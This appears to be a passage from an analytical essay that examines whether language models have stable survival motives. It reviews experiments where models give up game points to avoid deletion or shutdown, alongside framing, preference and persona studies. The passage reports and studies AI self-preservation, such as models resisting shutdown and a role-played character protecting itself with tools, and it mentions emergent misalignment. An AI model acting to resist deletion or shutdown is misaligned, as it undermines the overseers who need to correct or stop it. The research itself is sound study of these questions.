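To find out whether the amount at stake matters, an experimenter has to vary it by degrees. Mikaelson and colleagues did this with a game in which a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells the model to maximise its points. In five versions, the prompt also states that choosing 3 will bring a penalty, which is a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion, less computing power, restricted abilities or human oversight. In a sixth version, there is no penalty, and choosing 2 earns the model free time.

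The penalty or reward ranged from 0 to 10, with 50 runs at each level. An agent that wanted to avoid deletion should take the three points when the risk is small and settle for two when it is large. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six consequences, which gave 48 pairs. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 pairs, classed 17 as weak and only 5 as coherent, and concluded that these models lack unified preferences.

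The figure of five is probably too low. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they never moved in the wrong direction from one level to the next. With 50 runs per level, chance alone will often break that rule. Agent M would fail it more often than not, even though M's stakes sensitivity is the same at every level. GPT-4o went from always to never taking the three points as the risk of deletion varied, but the researchers classed this pair as weak because the change was uneven.

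The 26 flat results are more informative. Twelve of them come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were old when the study appeared. The next table shows how much each model's choices varied with the chance of deletion and the length of shutdown. A value of 100 points means the model always made its usual choice at one level and never made it at another.

| Model | Deletion | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
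| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved the same way whether deletion was impossible or certain. That counts against a survival motive in both, although the instruction to maximise points may have outweighed such a motive. A person would hardly accept certain death for a third point in a game, but she might if she thought the scenario was pretend, and the models may also have treated it as pretend.

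The other five models responded strongly to the risk of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the three points when the risk was 40 percent or less, and never when it was 50 percent or more. Claude Opus 4.1 took them only when the risk was zero. The zero level is a useful control because the prompt still mentions deletion. Felix would have avoided the option whenever the word appeared, whereas Opus 4.1 also took account of the number.

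Opus 4.1 nevertheless accepted even the longest shutdown imaginable. It may have treated shutdown as reversible, which would make the two results consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues think it more likely that a specialised safety mechanism responds only to deletion. Their data can't show which explanation is right because each consequence had only one wording. One could describe the same loss without the word "deleted", for instance by saying that no copy of the model would remain, and see whether Opus 4.1 still avoided it.

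Wording has caused problems in this kind of game before. Mikaelson and colleagues adapted the game from a 2024 study by Keeling and others, who threatened models with stated amounts of pain. Some models in that study treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". In the newer study, the prompt about restricted abilities defined its scale by the length of a shutdown, apparently by mistake, and this prompt produced the only gradual trade-off among the 48 pairs.

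A model might also avoid deletion only to keep earning points. To test this, the researchers told the models that they were playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often, but it would have taken them more often if it had been avoiding deletion to score in later rounds. In GPT-5, the effect of restricted abilities was no longer statistically significant, but its coefficient only moved from −0.20 to −0.16. The loss of significance may be due to the smaller sample, which had 10 runs per level instead of 50.

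Insensitivity to the stakes therefore counts against a survival motive mainly in the older models. For the newer models, which now have successors too, the results are evidence that the risk of deletion affects their choices in a game. The results don't show that these models would do anything harder than give up a point to avoid deletion.

### When labels decide the answer

Labels on the options carry no information about what anyone stands to gain or lose. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested how much labels matter using dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model must choose which of two groups will die, and the groups differ in features such as size, age, sex and species. Takemoto had reported that most of the models he tested broadly shared human priorities in these dilemmas, such as saving people before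 pets.

Oh and Demberg first repeated his experiment on Llama 2, a small model from Meta, and got almost identical results. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which changed the model's decisions, often reversing its preference. Swapping the two original labels between the scenarios also made a notable difference.

Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in Takemoto's scenarios. The groups' features were unevenly distributed between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a moral preference. If a model picks Case 1 in 60 percent of runs regardless of who is in the car, and Case 1 spares the younger group in 70 percent of the scenarios, the model will spare the young in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent of runs. This will look like a slight preference for the young, although age had no influence on the model's choices. When Oh and Demberg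 balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several features and seemed to choose at random.

A reversal caused by labels doesn't by itself show that a model has no preference. Suppose a model saves the larger group in 90 percent of runs when that option is Case 1, and in 40 percent when it is Case 2. The majority choice reverses, and the log-odds of saving the larger group are 2.20 and −0.41. If the label raises the first value by as much as it lowers the second, the log-odds without the label are their average, 0.90, which corresponds to saving the larger group 71 percent of the time. Both the label and the number of lives strongly influence this model's choice.

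Label effects count against a preference when the average preference across labels is close to zero, or when the preference's direction depends on which pair of labels the experimenter uses. Llama 2's preferences often reversed when the pair of labels changed, which is good evidence that it had no settled view about whom to save. We wouldn't say that a person cared about saving children if she saved them when their option was labelled "Case 1" but not when it was labelled "(A)".

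The models did much better when one option was clearly right, choosing accurately under all the variations of the prompt. Labels seem to have had most influence when the models had little other reason to prefer one option, much as the wording "saved" or "die" sways people who must choose between equally good programmes. Evidence that a label decided whether a model accepted permanent deletion would count much more strongly against the claim that it wants to survive.

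Llama 2 came out in 2023, and current models may not share its failures. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that paraphrases seldom had a significant effect. Newer models can also be very consistent when they choose between many pairs of outcomes. They may have more trouble acting on their choices than choosing consistently.

### Preferences that don't affect effort

*Paired-choice elicitation* is a common way to measure a model's preferences. Researchers repeatedly ask the model to choose between two outcomes, then fit a utility score to each, much like the Bradley–Terry ratings of tasks described earlier. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that such scores often fit models' choices well. The scores also revealed preferences that developers presumably hadn't intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

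In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality or animals of a given species, and the fourth was a government policy. Scores fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices.

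Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each piece as a competition entry and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered. They saw each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first entry wouldn't distort the result.

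If the models cared about the outcomes, the entries written for the preferred ones should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Zhou and Ackerman also made several other comparisons to check that something could change the quality of the work:

| First entry | Second entry | First entry won |
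|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranked high | Ordinary prompt | 48.6% |
| Plea to work as hard as possible | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. It lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words and led the models to use rarer vocabulary, while the preferred outcomes added fewer than two words. Larger gaps between the two outcomes' scores didn't change the results. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

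On the four writing tasks, the plea for effort produced better work than the ordinary prompt, so the models were not already doing their best and an incentive could have improved their work. The researchers had chosen those tasks partly because they left room for improvement. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, a strong plea brought no improvement, so an experiment using those tests could not have detected a motive even if the models had one.

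Critics also doubted that the models believed the prompts. It is hard to imagine a writing competition whose sponsor saves a thousand lives only if a particular essay wins. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the models' work in similar prompts, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their reasoning. The first point is weaker than the second because developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so a model could balk at helping a sponsor who funds weapons even if it thought the sponsor was fictional.

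Nobody gave these tasks to people, either, to measure how much better they wrote for a cause they preferred. Many people might not write any better. A good translator translates a letter accurately even if she dislikes the client, though she may care a great deal about what happens to her clients. Developers train models to work to a steady standard for all sorts of users, which could similarly keep the models' preferences from affecting the quality of their writing.

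If that is the explanation, preferences should have more influence where no such standard applies. A study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which Zhou and Ackerman mention, partly supports this. Models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In the charity bets in *Value Leakage*, models also skewed their estimates in favour of good causes. Those bets differed from the competition because the estimate itself decided who received the money, whereas a writer in the competition could only improve its chances of winning.

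Zhou and Ackerman's results are still strong evidence that one cannot infer a motive from paired choices alone. A model may consistently choose one outcome over another when asked, yet do no more to get the first than the second. The same caution applies to Mikaelson and colleagues' game, where avoiding deletion took a single digit. Zhou and Ackerman didn't offer the models anything for themselves, so their experiment doesn't directly test for a survival motive. It could be adapted to do so by making a model's continued operation depend on the quality of its essay. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

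### Reported motivation and performance

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The models tended to rate programming tasks high and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. When they repeated the question, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average.

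The ratings also predicted behaviour. In separate sessions, models usually chose the task they had rated higher, and then carried it out. Ratings given before a task had an average correlation of 0.33 with a language model's assessments of the finished work, so they accounted for about a ninth of the variation in those assessments. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation.

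This conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's results less than it might seem to. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, and a model may give a high rating of its motivation to write code because it writes code well. The rating would then predict performance even if the model didn't want anything. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the consequences of success.

In another part of their study, Nahum and colleagues similarly added sentences to the prompt that had nothing to do with the task. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but the sentences meant to motivate them had mixed effects on the quality of their work. Sentences calling a task meaningless or futile reliably lowered quality, but the one about futility also included the phrase "no point in trying hard". Like Zhou and Ackerman's plea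 for effort, this comes close to an instruction about how hard to work, and an obedient model would follow it whether or not it cared about the result.

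## Whether the human comparison carries over to language models

The human comparison has so far served as a counterexample to the invariance premise. That needs only facts about people, and would hold even if models were nothing like them. Used more ambitiously, the comparison becomes an analogy:

1. People and language models show the same kind of context-dependence.
2. Like cases deserve like verdicts.
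3. Context-dependence of this kind doesn't count against people's motives.
4. So it doesn't count against models' motives.

Few would dispute the third line, at least for ordinary framing effects. The analogy depends on whether models vary as people do, and on whether the same variation supports the same conclusion about both.

### How closely models resemble people

Early studies found limited similarity between how models and people respond to changes in wording. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) gave nine models survey questions with wording changes that shift people's answers. The models' answers generally didn't shift as people's do, and they also changed in response to typing errors and other alterations that make little difference to people. In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, Flusberg and Holmes (2024) found some human framing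 effects in models but not others.

Language models resemble people more closely in how they respond to gain and loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards with details about the options. The table shows, for each model, the percentage of safe choices under the gain wording minus the percentage under the loss wording.

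| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Every model showed a framing gap in the same direction as people, but for most models it was much larger than the 22 to 33 points that large human studies usually find. A group of 198 students showed a gap of 19 points in decisions where they had opened at most one card. Chandramouli and Gernand warn against comparing that figure with the models' because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and saw each topic in only one wording.

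More information usually shrank the gap, as complete descriptions do for people. But most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

None of these six models reasoned before answering, and models that do may behave differently. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which wording swayed conversational models but not reasoning models. In Wang and Zhang's survival vote, models with visible reasoning switched off chose B in 81 percent of trials under the group wording and 5 percent under the individual wording. With visible reasoning on, the figures were 25 percent and almost zero. The two conditions probably included different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. If reasoning explains most of it, some current models are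 no easier to sway through wording than people are.

The vote also shows how hard it is to compare the sizes of framing effects in models and people. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25 percent of the time to 35 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Wang and Zhang set the temperature at 0.1, which makes a model pick its most likely answer nearly every time. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would choose B 44 percent of the time under one wording and 56 percent under the other. At 0.1, the logits are ten times as large, and the model would choose B about 8 and 92 percent of the time, so a small shift in preference would look like an almost complete reversal. People have no temperature setting, and nobody gave them the same vote.

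Models also seem to overreact to *nudges*, features such as default options and highlighting that steer a choice without restricting it. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models choose between options in a table. The models' choices superficially resembled people's, but nudges affected the models much more. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment of this kind in which most models followed a misleading highlight 83 to 100 percent of the time, far more often than people did. Developers train models to infer what a user wants from small hints, so a model may take a highlight as an instruction. If so, the highlight would change the model's circumstances, but not those of a person who sees it as decoration.

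### Resemblances that aren't framing effects

Some studies find that people and models respond very similarly to changes that aren't equivalent reframings. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews and added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. For instance, a complaint about a wasteful purchase might be followed by a clause saying that it taught a valuable lesson. Five people and eleven models then judged whether each statement was positive or negative overall. The models tended to change their verdicts on the same statements as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52. Both groups responded more to a positive clause added to a complaint than to a negative clause added to praise.

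The added clauses contain new information, so a sensible reader should sometimes change her mind. The study shows that models weigh good and bad news somewhat as people do, but not that they share the human tendency to choose differently when only the wording changes.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) has a similar problem. It tests whether prospect theory predicts the choices of five models. The options were a certain half point, an even chance of one point and a one-in-four chance of two points, so all three had the same average payoff. In a border dispute, the models deployed troops, the middle option, in 75 percent of answers when the text stressed a threat to their territory and 33 percent when it stressed an opportunity. In a business merger, the description made almost no difference. In a career decision, the effect reversed, and the models took the safe job 87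 percent of the time under the threatening description and 42 percent under the hopeful one.

Payne takes this unevenness as a sign that different kinds of language carry different attitudes to risk. But the descriptions also changed the circumstances. The largest effect came from a scenario about a sports coach with two minutes left to play, whose team was tied in one version and 15 points behind in the other. A coach that far behind has good reason to gamble, while a worker whose industry is laying people off has good reason to take a safe job. A sensible person would therefore show the usual effect in the match and the reversed one in the career decision.

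In *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, models chose between rewards paid at different times. Like people, they showed the *hidden-zero effect*, becoming more willing to wait when an option such as "$5 today" was written as "$5 today and $0 in a month", which means the same thing. Larger sums also made the models more patient, as they do people, but this isn't purely a framing effect, because changing the sum changes the stakes.

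Yet the models discounted delayed rewards differently from people. People's choices fit *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *A* after a delay *t* is worth *A*/(1 + *kt*), where *k* measures impatience. The models' choices fit *exponential discounting*, in which it is worth *A*·δ^*t*, where δ is a fixed number below 1. Suppose a person's *k* is 0.2 per day. She prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, because 110/1.2 is only about £92. If both payments are delayed by another thirty days, they are worth about £14.30 and £15.30 to her now, so she prefers the larger one. An exponential discounter would never switch in this way, because the extra thirty days multiply both values by the same number.

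Some models therefore vary in the same way as people, but only for some effects. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that more advanced or larger models respond more like people when a task concerns preferences, but often give rational answers when it concerns beliefs. Anyone who uses the human comparison to defend the claim that a model has a stable motive therefore has to show that people respond similarly to the particular change that altered the model's behaviour, not just that people show framing effects in general.

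### The copying problem

A close match between human and model responses would still be hard to interpret. A model that learns from human text may pick up the way people respond to "saved" and "die" without the concern for lives that, according to prospect theory, underlies the human response. Similarly, a child may pick up a parent's lisp without having the unusual teeth or tongue that caused it.

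If a model that wanted to survive and a model that merely imitated people were equally likely to show human-like framing effects, then finding those effects would not by itself help show which kind a model was, so it would support neither the defender nor the sceptic.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models recognize what famous experiments are supposed to show and respond accordingly. In half the trials, the prompt named the psychological effect being tested. In the other half, it presented the same task as routine. Some trials used the textbook scenario and others an invented one with the same structure. Some prompts also described the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". The framing experiment used only gpt-oss-120B, a larger relative of the model in the upgrade scenarios. The table gives the difference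 in responses between the wordings in percentage points. Positive figures mean the model leaned the way people do.

| Scenario and persona | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, no persona | 2 | 62 |
| Invented, no persona | 2 | 79 |
| Textbook, sceptical persona | 4 | −32 |
| Invented, sceptical persona | −14 | −46 |

The model produced the human pattern only when the prompt named the experiment. A test of conformity gave a similar result. In Asch's experiment, about a third of people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never did so until the prompt named Asch. On the textbook version, it then followed the group in 83 percent of the trials where the group was wrong, sometimes after stating the correct answer. This looks much more like playing the part of a research subject than giving in to pressure.

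The larger framing effect in the invented scenario suggests that the model wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. It could still have learned the general pattern that people in framing experiments gamble more when they read about losses. But there was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not mean much.

The two-point gaps are also weak evidence that wording had no effect. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, which left little room for a gap. If the shares were 99 and 97 percent, for example, the difference in log-odds would be about as large as between 64 and 36 percent, a typical human effect. With about 160 answers for each wording, the gap could equally be due to chance. The experiment would need a more attractive gamble, so that the model was close to switching between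 the options, before it could show that wording had no effect.

Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing gaps without telling the models what the study was about. But in two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the gap that remained after they had read cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". This is the scenario most like the disease problem. The models may have recognised it, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths.

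### Separating copying from a shared cause

The alternative to copying is that a common cause produces the effect in both people and models. Payne proposes that language itself carries the bias, so any person or model that learns the language acquires it. In support, he notes that the framing effect disappeared when he gave two models the same choices in mathematical notation. But in its published reasoning, o3 treats the value of an outcome as proportional to its size, apparently because the problem defined it that way. If so, the problem itself specified the model's attitude to risk, and indifference between the options was the correct answer.

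*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* proposes a more specific mechanism. A model represents each word or number as a position in a space where related meanings lie close together. Large sums of money lay closer to words about delay and the future, which might make the model more likely to choose the later reward. The study suggests that human biases may come partly from organising meaning in a similar way.

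Starlings also show a framing effect, so at least one cause of such effects doesn't depend on language. Language models may have only the linguistic causes.

Researchers could help separate the explanations by training two small models on texts that differ only in how the people in them respond to gains and losses. In one set, people would gamble to avoid losses, as real people do, and in the other they would gamble for gains. If the models copy human framing effects from text, each should reproduce the pattern in its own training set. If the effect has another cause, such as the way networks represent numbers, it should push both models in the same direction.

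Little-known details of human behaviour are better tests of the comparison than famous results. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found no decimal effect, in which people discount round sums differently from sums with odd cents, and presents this as evidence that models aren't just repeating published findings. But few texts mention the decimal effect, so a model that copied only well-known results would miss it anyway. The models' exponential discounting seems to be better evidence, because such a model would discount hyperbolically, as textbooks describe people doing.

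Bose suggests giving a model the wrong label for a task, for instance by calling a conformity task a study of *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The model would show anchoring if it follows the label and conform if it recognises the task.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen ask whether models' choices come from structured internal representations or from matching surface patterns, and whether models' risk and time preferences are related, as people's are. To show that such a structure causes the choices, researchers would have to find it, then alter it and see whether the choices changed. For instance, they could move the representation of a sum of money closer to words about the future and check whether the model became more patient.

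Finding the same framing effect in people and models would not establish that models have a survival motive. If both choose the later reward because of where numbers appear among other words, the cause they share has nothing to do with wanting to live. A shared cause would support the motive only if it included some concern for the outcome, which would need separate evidence.

### What we know about people before they answer

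Much of that evidence about people is available before anyone gives them a questionnaire. People need food and air, and they suffer without them. Their ancestors who were indifferent to danger left fewer descendants. Small children back away from steep drops before they have heard any stories about death, so they can't have copied the behaviour from stories. What adults pay, learn and attempt in order to stay alive is further evidence.

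Language models have no comparable history. Training adjusts a network to improve its predictions or its ratings, and does not reward it for protecting itself from shutdown. The network learns to write about death entirely from text by humans, who are mortal.

This difference affects the principle that like cases deserve like verdicts. Suppose, for illustration, that some inconsistency is twice as likely in an agent without a survival motive as in an agent with one. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favor of a person having the motive, the inconsistency lowers them to 500 to 1, and we still have almost no doubt that the person has it. If the odds for a model were even, they fall to 1 to 2. The inconsistency has the same weight as evidence in both cases, but we can reasonably reach different conclusions because we knew different things about the person and the model beforehand.

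Someone who thinks models have motives can reply that a model's lack of an evolutionary history leaves open whether it wishes to survive, because evolution may not be the only way to produce that wish. A model could acquire it by learning from the writing of people who have it, or could work out that it needs to stay in operation to finish its tasks.

Training can produce tendencies that nobody intended. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* compares this to breeding mice for speed through a maze with holes in its walls. The breeder wants mice that are good at mazes, but gets mice that slip through the holes. So the fact that developers never set out to train a survival motive is weak evidence that models lack one.

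So the argument from history is only a reason to ask for more evidence from models than we would from a person. Wang and Zhang list among their study's limitations that language models "do not possess intrinsic survival drives". They may be right, but they give no argument for it, and their voting experiment can't show it.

Defenders also complain of a double standard. We credit a person who protects her life with a motive, and if wording sways her, we call that a lapse. Sceptics dismiss a model's resistance to shutdown as imitation but treat its sensitivity to wording as proof that it never had a motive, so nothing the model did could count as evidence of one.

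It is a double standard to say, without giving a reason for the difference, that framing sensitivity rules out stable motives in models but not in people. But treating the two differently isn't always a double standard. We discount a person's pleas for her life if we know she is acting, so the rule that a scripted plea is weaker evidence of what the speaker wants applies to people as well as models. A sceptic who uses this rule should be able to say what behaviour a script wouldn't explain, such as resistance that rises and falls with the danger to the model rather than the danger to the character it is playing.

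Those who defend the idea that models have stable motives also apply a double standard if they count a model's consistent choices as evidence of a motive but excuse its inconsistent ones because humans are inconsistent too.

### Whose motive it would be

A patient who answers differently under two wordings is the same person both times, but it is less clear who gives the two answers when a language model does this. A motive might belong to the trained network, to the persona it usually presents, or to a character that developed in a single conversation.

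Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* that a conversational model is best understood as playing a part, and perhaps as keeping several possible parts open at once. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A model can answer every question and then name an object that fits all its answers, but if someone reruns the last step, it may name a different object that also fits, because it had not settled on either. Similarly, a model may start a conversation without having settled on a character who fears shutdown or one who doesn't care, and a few words of the prompt may determine which one it plays.

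If so, two wordings might bring out two characters, each quite consistent. The difference between their answers would then not be evidence for or against either character having a stable motive. The comparison with the patient would also be weaker, because she is the same person whichever form she reads.

Personas can have very large effects. In Bose's framing experiment, one sentence about being sceptical turned a 62-point gap into a 32-point gap in the opposite direction. In another experiment, a peer asked the model for a burdensome favour. A persona described as warm and cooperative agreed every time, and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not the peer had first done the model a favour. However, describing someone as comfortable disagreeing with others is close to instructing them to disagree. People would also change their behaviour if an experimenter asked them to act like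 a sceptic, so a fair comparison would give them the same sentence.

An actor keeps her motive to survive whatever role she plays. A woman playing Juliet pretends to stab herself each night, but she still looks both ways when she crosses the road after the show. If the theatre caught fire in the last act, she would stop acting and run. Her performance may depend on the script, the director and the other actors, but that doesn't make her wish to live less stable.

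A network may not have anything like the human actor who keeps the same motives across different roles. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter says that before post-training, a model can perform a vast range of personas with no apparent preference among them. If that is right, the network itself probably has no wish to survive at that stage, though later training could add one. The newsletter's claim is a general description, not an experimental result.

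To look for the equivalent of Juliet running from the fire, an experimenter could give the same model many personas, including some who welcome death or don't care about their own future, and then reveal a threat to the network that is unrelated to the story. If all the personas tried to prevent the damage, by means that suited their different situations, the motive would seem to belong to the network. If only the fearful personas did, the motive would belong to them. If the personas responded to the threat only when it was part of the story, the model would just be writing convincing characters.

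A motive that belongs to a persona could still be stable enough to matter. If a model's usual character reliably protected itself, its operators would have to plan for that. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model playing a character who wants to survive could do as much damage as someone who really wants to, if the model can send emails or use other tools. A short-lived motive can matter too. A chess player's wish to win lasts only an afternoon, but it explains her moves during the game.

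Anyone who attributes a motive to a model should therefore specify whether it belongs to the network or to one of its personas, because the two claims require different tests. Variation between personas is strong evidence against a motive in the network, unless the personas have good reasons to act differently, but it is hardly evidence against a motive in a single persona. To test for a persona's motive, an experimenter has to keep the persona fixed and change only the wording.

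### Speaking of habits instead

The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter recommends suspending judgment on whether models have general values and measuring "narrowly contextual habits" instead. It warns against relying on analogies with human psychology, but notes that people also misreport their preferences and act differently in laboratories than in ordinary life.

When a user asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit a sanctuary in Thailand, models tend to recommend the sanctuary on ethical grounds. But in Travel Agent Compassion, a test in which a model books trips on a user's behalf, some of the same models choose the trek. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests that the direct question makes the expected answer obvious, since most writing that compares the two options comes from animal advocates. On this view, a model that answers well does so by recognising a familiar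 pattern, whether or not it cares about elephants.

The example is a good reason not to infer a motive from an answer to a leading question. It doesn't quite show that the models lack any concern for elephants, because booking a trip adds a competing reason. A human travel agent who dislikes elephant treks may still sell them to customers who want one. To tell a weak concern from none, researchers could vary how much the animals suffer and how much the customer would lose by going elsewhere.

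The proposal works well for reporting results. A researcher can write "This model resists shutdown in 16 percent of runs under this prompt" without taking a view on what the model wants. But the word "habit" isn't neutral, because habits don't depend on consequences. A habit of avoiding the word "deletion" would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices in the points game depended on the size of the risk. A more complicated habit could vary with the risk, but each such addition makes the habit harder to distinguish from a motive.

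Habits also give little guidance about new situations. A company that knows only how a model behaves in ten settings has no basis for predicting its behavior in an eleventh unless something connects them. A motive would be one such connection, because a model with a motive can be expected to find new means to the same end.

Some evidence suggests that models' tendencies can be broader than separate habits. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses *emergent misalignment*, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to behave like a stereotypical villain in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Unrelated habits shouldn't all change at once like that. However, the original experiments used only simple conversations, and behaving like a villain in general isn't the same as wanting to survive. It is reasonable to describe a model's resistance to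 shutdown as a habit until someone has tested it in settings where the usual cues are missing and the model still has something to lose.
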